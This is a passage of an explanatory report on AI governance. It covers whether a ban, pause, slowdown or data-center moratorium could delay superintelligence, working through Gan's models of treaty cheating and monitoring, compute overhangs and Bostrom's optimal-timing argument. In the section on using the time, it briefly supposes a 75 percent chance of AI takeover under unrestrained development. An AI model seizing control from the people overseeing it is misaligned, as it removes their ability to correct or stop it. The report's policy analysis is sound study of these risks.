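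Maas has collected about 160 possible cases of restraint and says that many need much more study. He suspects the true number is higher, because historians write less about weapons that nobody built. People may also overlook restraint because they assume afterwards that the technology would never have worked. A similar collection, AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, includes geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate, for instance to cool the planet). It estimates that geoengineering would be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century, yet no country has tried it on a large scale.

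Critics answer that most of these technologies were expensive, unwanted or easy to see. Teller's bomb would have been far too large for any sensible military purpose. Radioactive dust was an inferior weapon for a country that had nuclear bombs. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to the belief that petrol cars were more masculine, but batteries were also much worse than petrol engines for most of the 20th century. Geoengineering is a better example because it might be fairly cheap, but other countries would notice it at once, and its main benefits lie decades ahead. The cancelled programme on thinking machines shows only that a government can lose interest in AI for a while, because companies later did the work.

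Maas's cases are good evidence against the idea that anything useful and possible will soon be built. *Can a technology really be stopped?* makes a similar argument from ordinary regulation, claiming that burdensome rules all but destroyed the American nuclear power industry. But the critics are right that few of the cases involved a technology that was cheap, valuable and easy to hide. A ban on AI would eventually face all three problems together if methods kept improving.

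The record is also too short to support near-certainty. The oldest treaty in the table is 56 years old, and even a perfect record over that time would show only that breaches probably happened less than about once every 19 years. Maas notes that unilateral restraint has been easiest when a technology took a long time to develop, made no money during development, belonged to a single institution or disgusted the public. He thinks these conditions are absent or weaker for AI, and that history offers no blueprint for a reliable policy.

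## Why a delay, a slowdown or a national ban may not be enough

Governments that could not agree on a worldwide halt might still pause development for a fixed time, slow it down, ban it in one country or stop the construction of data centers. Any of these would probably delay advanced AI, but how much of the delay lasts depends on what people can keep doing in the meantime.

| Measure | What it stops | What continues | What happens when it ends |
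|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-term pause | Training of more capable models | Use of existing models, chip production, work on cheaper methods | Training resumes with more chips and better methods |
| Slower pace | Part of frontier research | The rest of it | Developers speed up again, if they have not already reached the level people feared |
| Ban in one country | Legal development there | Development everywhere else | The country resumes, perhaps from behind |
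| Stop to new data centers | Growth in computing power | Training in existing data centers | Construction resumes |

### A pause with an end date

In its August 2026 proposal *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, a research non-profit, says the United States could impose a pause with almost no preparation by requiring AI companies to use all their computing power to serve outside customers. Companies would keep earning money but could not train new models. They could still create training data before the pause and use it afterwards, and their staff could keep finding cheaper ways to run existing models. The AI Futures Project sees such a pause as a stopgap until better rules are ready.

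Chip factories would also keep working. If computing power doubled every six months, as Gan assumes in a model of a pause, companies would have about 1,000 times as much after five years. They could use the new chips to serve customers during the pause and to train models as soon as it ended.

A fixed-term pause needs repeated renewal to last for decades. If a five-year pause had a 90 percent chance of renewal each time, it would have a 39 percent chance of lasting 50 years. By contrast, a ban without an end date stays in force if legislators do nothing.

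### A slower pace

The AI Futures Project also proposes ways to slow development without stopping it. Companies might have to spend at least 70 percent of their computing power on outside customers and 25 percent on safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable. They would have to publish the results of their safety research and most of its code, so a company that used this research to improve its models would share the improvements with its competitors. Alternatively, the government could require companies to use only models at least nine months old in their AI research. The AI Futures Project would ideally have outside assessors estimate the danger each company is creating and the government cap it, but considers this hard to run well. One example is a limit of 1 percent a month on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster.

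A slowdown delays every level of AI without preventing any of them. If the remaining work on superintelligence would take two years at full speed, it would take eight years at a quarter of that speed.

Slowing down can also backfire if a rival does not do the same. In one of Gan's simulations, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent when a leader and a follower race at full speed. Capping the leader's monthly risk raises the chance to 97 percent, and making the leader's researchers use older models raises it to 87 percent. Both rules slow the leader most near the end, when models are most capable. That lets the follower catch up, and Gan assumes that the follower's safety knowledge grows only half as fast as the leader's. A rule that sets capability research at 5 percent of the leader's compute and safety research at 25 percent spreads the delay more evenly and lowers the chance of catastrophe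 to 41 percent.

These results assume that the danger ends once either country reaches the top of the capability scale. If the danger lasts until both countries reach the top, the same rule lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 99 to 86 percent.

### A ban in one country

A ban in the United States alone would stop most of the leading developers, but others would catch up. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months, and estimates that China would need about a year to close it if American companies stopped. That is longer than the current lead because Chinese companies learn a lot from American models and methods, and would soon have no new ones to study.

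Gan expresses this as a formula. Let δ be the share of the remaining gap that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader, and let u be the ratio of this learning to the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops. If the follower's own research continues at a constant speed,

catch-up time = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ

catch-up time ÷ lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u

A follower that relied entirely on its own research would need exactly the length of the lead to catch up. One that got 80 percent of its progress from the leader (u = 4) would need twice as long, or 12 months for a six-month lead. Gan took both the lead and the catch-up time from the AI Futures Project and used them to calculate how much the follower must be learning from the leader, so Gan's model is not independent evidence for the 12 months.

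A ban by the leader could still delay superintelligence for much longer than a year, because once the follower catches up, it has nobody left to learn from. In Gan's example, the follower's own research advances at about an eighth of the leader's full speed. That research would speed up as the follower gained chips, though, and American researchers might move abroad to help.

The ban might also end early. The AI Futures Project suggests that the United States could speed up again if China were about to become dominant. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) calls a pause by the leading developer "self-limiting" because it expires when a competitor catches up. By this reasoning, a national ban would last only while nobody else was close to passing the limit.

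### A stop to new data centers

In March 2026, six months before the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, Senator Sanders introduced a bill that targets data centers instead of models. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), S. 4214, would ban anyone from building or upgrading an AI data center in the United States. The bill covers any site where a company develops or runs AI models at scale. It also covers sites with a capacity of more than 20 megawatts, enough for about 15,000 H100s, if they can supply at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers or cool their hardware with liquid.

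Companies could keep using their existing data centers to train models as well as serve customers. The 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI had in 2025 would power almost 1.5 million H100s, which together could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in just over three days.

Researchers would also keep improving their methods, though perhaps more slowly, because they would have to share a fixed supply of chips for experiments. The size of the slowdown would depend partly on what counts as "upgrading", which the bill does not define. If upgrading includes replacing old chips, American computing power would shrink as those chips wore out.

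To discourage companies from building abroad, the bill would forbid exports of chips and computers for AI data centers to any country without comparable laws. Hardly any country would qualify at first, because its laws would have to guarantee many things that the United States does not yet guarantee either. The ban would hurt countries that depend on American suppliers, but China could continue developing AI with its own chips.

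The moratorium has no end date. Under the bill, it would last until Congress passed laws that provide for federal approval of AI products before release, prevent AI from displacing workers, share the industry's wealth with the public and give communities a veto over nearby data centers. But a later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting these conditions, and none of them limits how capable a model a company may train.

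### Why a mutual pause gets harder to keep

Two rival countries that pause together avoid the main weakness of a national ban, because neither falls behind. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, modelled how long both would want to continue the pause. In the main example, the leader is six months ahead and they agree to pause for 36 months.

While the leader and the follower both comply with a pause, the gap between them stays the same but their stocks of chips grow. If the follower starts a secret project later in the pause, it has more chips and catches up sooner. It would need 12 months to catch up if it started at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it started after a year and 5.7 months if it started after two years. The leader has that long to discover the project and restart its own.

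Gan then gives each outcome a value. A country gets 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, 3.2 if it cheats successfully and 0.6 if it keeps waiting while the other cheats. If a country discovers the other's cheating in time, it restarts development and both get 1.0. A cheater with a 32 percent chance of discovery therefore gets 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 on average, or about 2.5, which is no better than complying.

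The amount of monitoring needed to reach 32 percent depends on the time available. If inspectors would discover a secret project at an average rate of m times per month, the chance that they discover it within w months is

1 − e^(−mw)

For this to be 32 percent, m must be 0.383 ÷ w, so halving the time available, w, doubles the monitoring needed. Each country loses 27m from monitoring and gains 1.5 from avoiding a race, so neither will accept an m above 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.056. At that rate, inspectors need at least 6.9 months. The time available falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9.

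| Months into the pause | Time for the follower to catch up | Value of pausing after paying for monitoring (racing is worth 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.70 |

If the follower also agrees to match the leader's safety research, and inspectors verify that it does, pausing becomes safer and both countries have reason to continue until a later date, month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring instead extends the date to month 31.8. By then the pause has only about four months left, which is too little time for the follower to catch up in secret, so the model no longer applies.

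If the leader needs two months to restart after discovering a secret project, the date moves forward from month 18.9 to month 10.9. Doubling the cost of monitoring rules out an agreement from the start. Giving the follower as much computing power as the leader also rules one out, because the follower could then close the six-month gap in 4.4 months.

These dates illustrate a scenario and do not forecast how long a real treaty would last. Gan chose the outcome values and monitoring cost without evidence, and assumed that the follower would always have 12 months to respond if the leader cheated. If that time shrank too, the date could fall to month 12.4.

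The result also changes a great deal if governments believe a race is as dangerous as in Gan's simulations. The main example assumes a 40 percent chance that a race ends in catastrophe. At 80 percent, a country that discovers cheating would at first rather let the other win than join the race, so its threat to restart development doesn't deter cheating. Safety research makes the threat believable after about six months, but both countries then have reason to keep the agreement only until month 10.4.

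The direction is more believable than any of the dates. In the model, the time to respond shrinks because the stock of chips grows. A cap on chip production, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft allows, would therefore stop that time from shrinking.

Even when both countries want to keep such an agreement, it is far from guaranteeing a halt. A 32 percent chance of discovery is enough to remove the incentive to cheat, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. At the start of the pause, the most monitoring both countries would pay for gives a 49 percent chance of discovering cheating in time. Raising that chance to 99 percent would cost each country about seven times what it gains from the agreement.

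### What happens when a pause ends

If chips and ideas pile up during a pause, developers can use them all at once when it ends. Researchers call this an overhang, and the AI Futures Project calls it "dry tinder". Bostrom warns that the resulting jump could be more dangerous than steady progress, partly because people would have had no chance to get used to weaker systems. In the extreme case, the pause would last until an ordinary consumer computer could run a superintelligence, and governments could no longer control it.

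Gan's formulas give a rough estimate of how large the jump could be. They cover the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, which would last 18 months at full speed. The table assumes that developers pause at the start of this period while their computing power keeps doubling every six months.

| Length of pause | Time needed after the pause | Net delay |
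|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | None |
| 1 year | 11.2 months | 5.2 months |
| 2 years | 6.5 months | 12.5 months |
| 3 years | 3.6 months | 21.6 months |
| 5 years | 1 month | 43 months |

A five-year pause would still postpone the end of the stretch by more than three and a half years, but people would then have one month instead of 18 to notice and correct mistakes.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that the harm from extra chips built up during a pause depends on how dangerous AI would have been without the pause. If a rapid takeoff was already 99 percent likely to kill everyone, speeding it up a hundredfold could hardly make things worse. But if the risk was 10 percent, and a shortage of computing power would have kept progress gradual, the extra chips could create a dangerous jump.

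Nobody has tested this with AI, because the voluntary pauses of 2026 lasted only weeks. Evidence from other fields is mixed. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958. When the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, it set off dozens of bombs in about two months, including the largest in history. Biologists who paused some experiments on recombinant DNA in 1974, an example that Grace also cites, resumed them under agreed safety rules without a disaster. The second case is more encouraging about the rules than about the overhang, because biologists were not building up a stock of equipment to use when the pause ended.

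The overhang may well be smaller than in the table. Investors would buy fewer chips if companies could not use them for training. Epoch AI estimates that research took about 60 percent of Anthropic's spending on computing in 2025. Developers would also lack experience with methods that work only in large training runs. But customer demand could keep the stock of chips growing quickly, and researchers could keep developing ideas in small experiments unless governments restricted those too.

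In Gan's simulations, a three-year mutual pause with safety research cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80 percent to 2.3 percent, despite the extra chips, if the danger ends when the first country finishes. But the simulations assume that the danger of training a stronger AI model depends only on how much capability it adds and how much people know about safety. They leave out any danger from the speed of the change, which is what people who worry about an overhang fear, so they do not settle whether a sudden jump in capability would be dangerous.

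The AI Futures Project proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", which is meant to ensure that if the agreement collapsed, the two countries would lose their chips instead of using them to race. This would have to work during a crisis, when both governments would most want to keep their chips. Closing the chip factories at the start would prevent much of the overhang, but it would make a secret cluster more valuable. A hidden site with 100,000 chips, which gives its owner little advantage when the world has many millions, could give a decisive one if almost no other chips existed.

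### What people could do with the time

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, gives a detailed proposal for using a long delay, called Plan A. Under the plan, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, and they begin a five-year pause in 2035. Inspectors count the chips and audit the data centers, and developers train models only in audited clusters. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies catch up with the frontier. A launch post for *AI 2040* describes the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction, and says that superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

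Plan A aims only to slow superintelligence down until the world is ready. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan is based on the view that people cannot prevent superintelligence. The five-year pause would also have to last beyond every date in Gan's main example, so it would need cheaper monitoring, a slower build-up of chips or a stronger shared fear of racing.

The most obvious use of the extra time is safety research. In an example with invented numbers, the AI Futures Project supposes that unrestrained development has a 75 percent chance of ending in an AI takeover. Capping each company's risk might reduce this to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that reducing the risk much further would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows, and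 would therefore probably require an international agreement. Amodei, in his second essay on pacing, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", and Lifland reads the essay as implying that a slowdown in the United States could be enough.

Governments could also use the time to build verification tools. The security features that would let inspectors monitor chips remotely might take two to five years to develop, but a pause by the United States alone might provide only about one year. Such a pause would therefore have to lead to an agreement before the best tools were ready, and inspectors would at first have to rely on cruder methods, such as switching chips off.

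An American pause could make such an agreement more likely. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious. The AI Futures Project thinks China might slow down too, because it also wants AI to be safe. It also expects that officials would learn from applying the rules at home first. But Bostrom points out that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would do more good.

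A temporary delay can be worth having. Grace criticises the habit of treating any delay that cannot last forever as no delay at all.

### The cost of waiting

Bostrom's paper on timing describes what people would lose if superintelligence were delayed. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and a safe superintelligence might cure most of the diseases that kill them. Bostrom therefore compares developing it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, since refusing the surgery avoids its risks but leaves the disease untreated.

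In the simplest version of the argument, people alive today have an average of 40 years left. With superintelligence, they could live about 1,400 years on average, if medicine kept everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching it immediately then increases average life expectancy if the chance x that it kills everyone satisfies

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97 percent. However, the choice is only between launching now and never launching. If safety research reduces the risk each year, waiting can be better. Let p be the present risk, r the rate at which research reduces it, m₀ the yearly death rate today and m₁ the death rate after a successful launch. The best time to wait is

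t = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if this is negative. With m₀ at 1 in 40 and m₁ at 1 in 1,400, the formula gives:

| Risk if launched now | Best wait if research cuts the risk by 10% a year | Best wait if it cuts the risk by 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 7 months |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

In Bostrom's model, the best wait before launching superintelligence is usually a few years, and never launching is best only if the initial risk is extremely high and research barely reduces it. The best wait is longer if people are less willing to gamble their present lives on much longer ones. It is also longer if they care less about the distant future, unless life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer. If doctors found a way to slow ageing without superintelligence, people would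 lose less by waiting, and Bostrom would accept much longer delays.

The main objection is that these calculations count only people who are alive now. A disaster that killed everyone would also prevent all later generations from existing. Bostrom argued in earlier work that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made such a disaster less likely. In an online discussion of the paper, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a commenter who appears to be Bostrom wrote that he would not, all things considered, endorse its focus on existing people.

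Whether or not the argument is ethically sound, it matters for how long a ban would last. People who are old or seriously ill have the most to gain from an early launch and the least time to wait. Their number would not fall during a halt, and each medical success with a permitted AI system would give them another reason to ask for more advanced ones.

### When a delay lasts, and when it helps

A delay makes later AI safer only if people learn enough during it to outweigh the build-up of chips and the risks from existing systems. How much they can learn depends on when the delay comes. Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest soon after a system capable of superintelligence exists but before anyone deploys it widely, because researchers can then test the real system. He therefore favours moving quickly to that point and then pausing, perhaps for months or a few years.

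A halt would have to stop developers before that point. Once the system existed, its owner would have to keep the weights secret and resist using them, and no inspector could later prove that every copy was gone. An earlier pause avoids this danger but leaves researchers with only weaker systems to study. The AI Futures Project favours aggressive limits by about the time AI can fully automate software engineering. It warns that a government that waits until then may change its mind, or may not agree that the time has come until developers have passed more dangerous milestones.

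A delay becomes prevention if a lasting rule replaces it before it ends and the yearly chance of a breach then falls towards zero fast enough. For example, a three-year pause could give two governments time to build a monitoring system, stop the growth in chips and restrict research into better methods. If they resumed development without taking these steps, the pause would only have delayed advanced AI.

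A temporary ban can also become permanent without anyone planning it. Bostrom imagines decision-makers who always prefer to launch a little later, and successors who find new reasons to do the same. A moratorium like the one in S. 4214, which stays in force until Congress acts, would make repeated delay easier. But Bostrom expects competition to prevent endless postponement in most cases. He thinks such postponement is more likely if a single developer dominates or an international body controls the timing for everyone.
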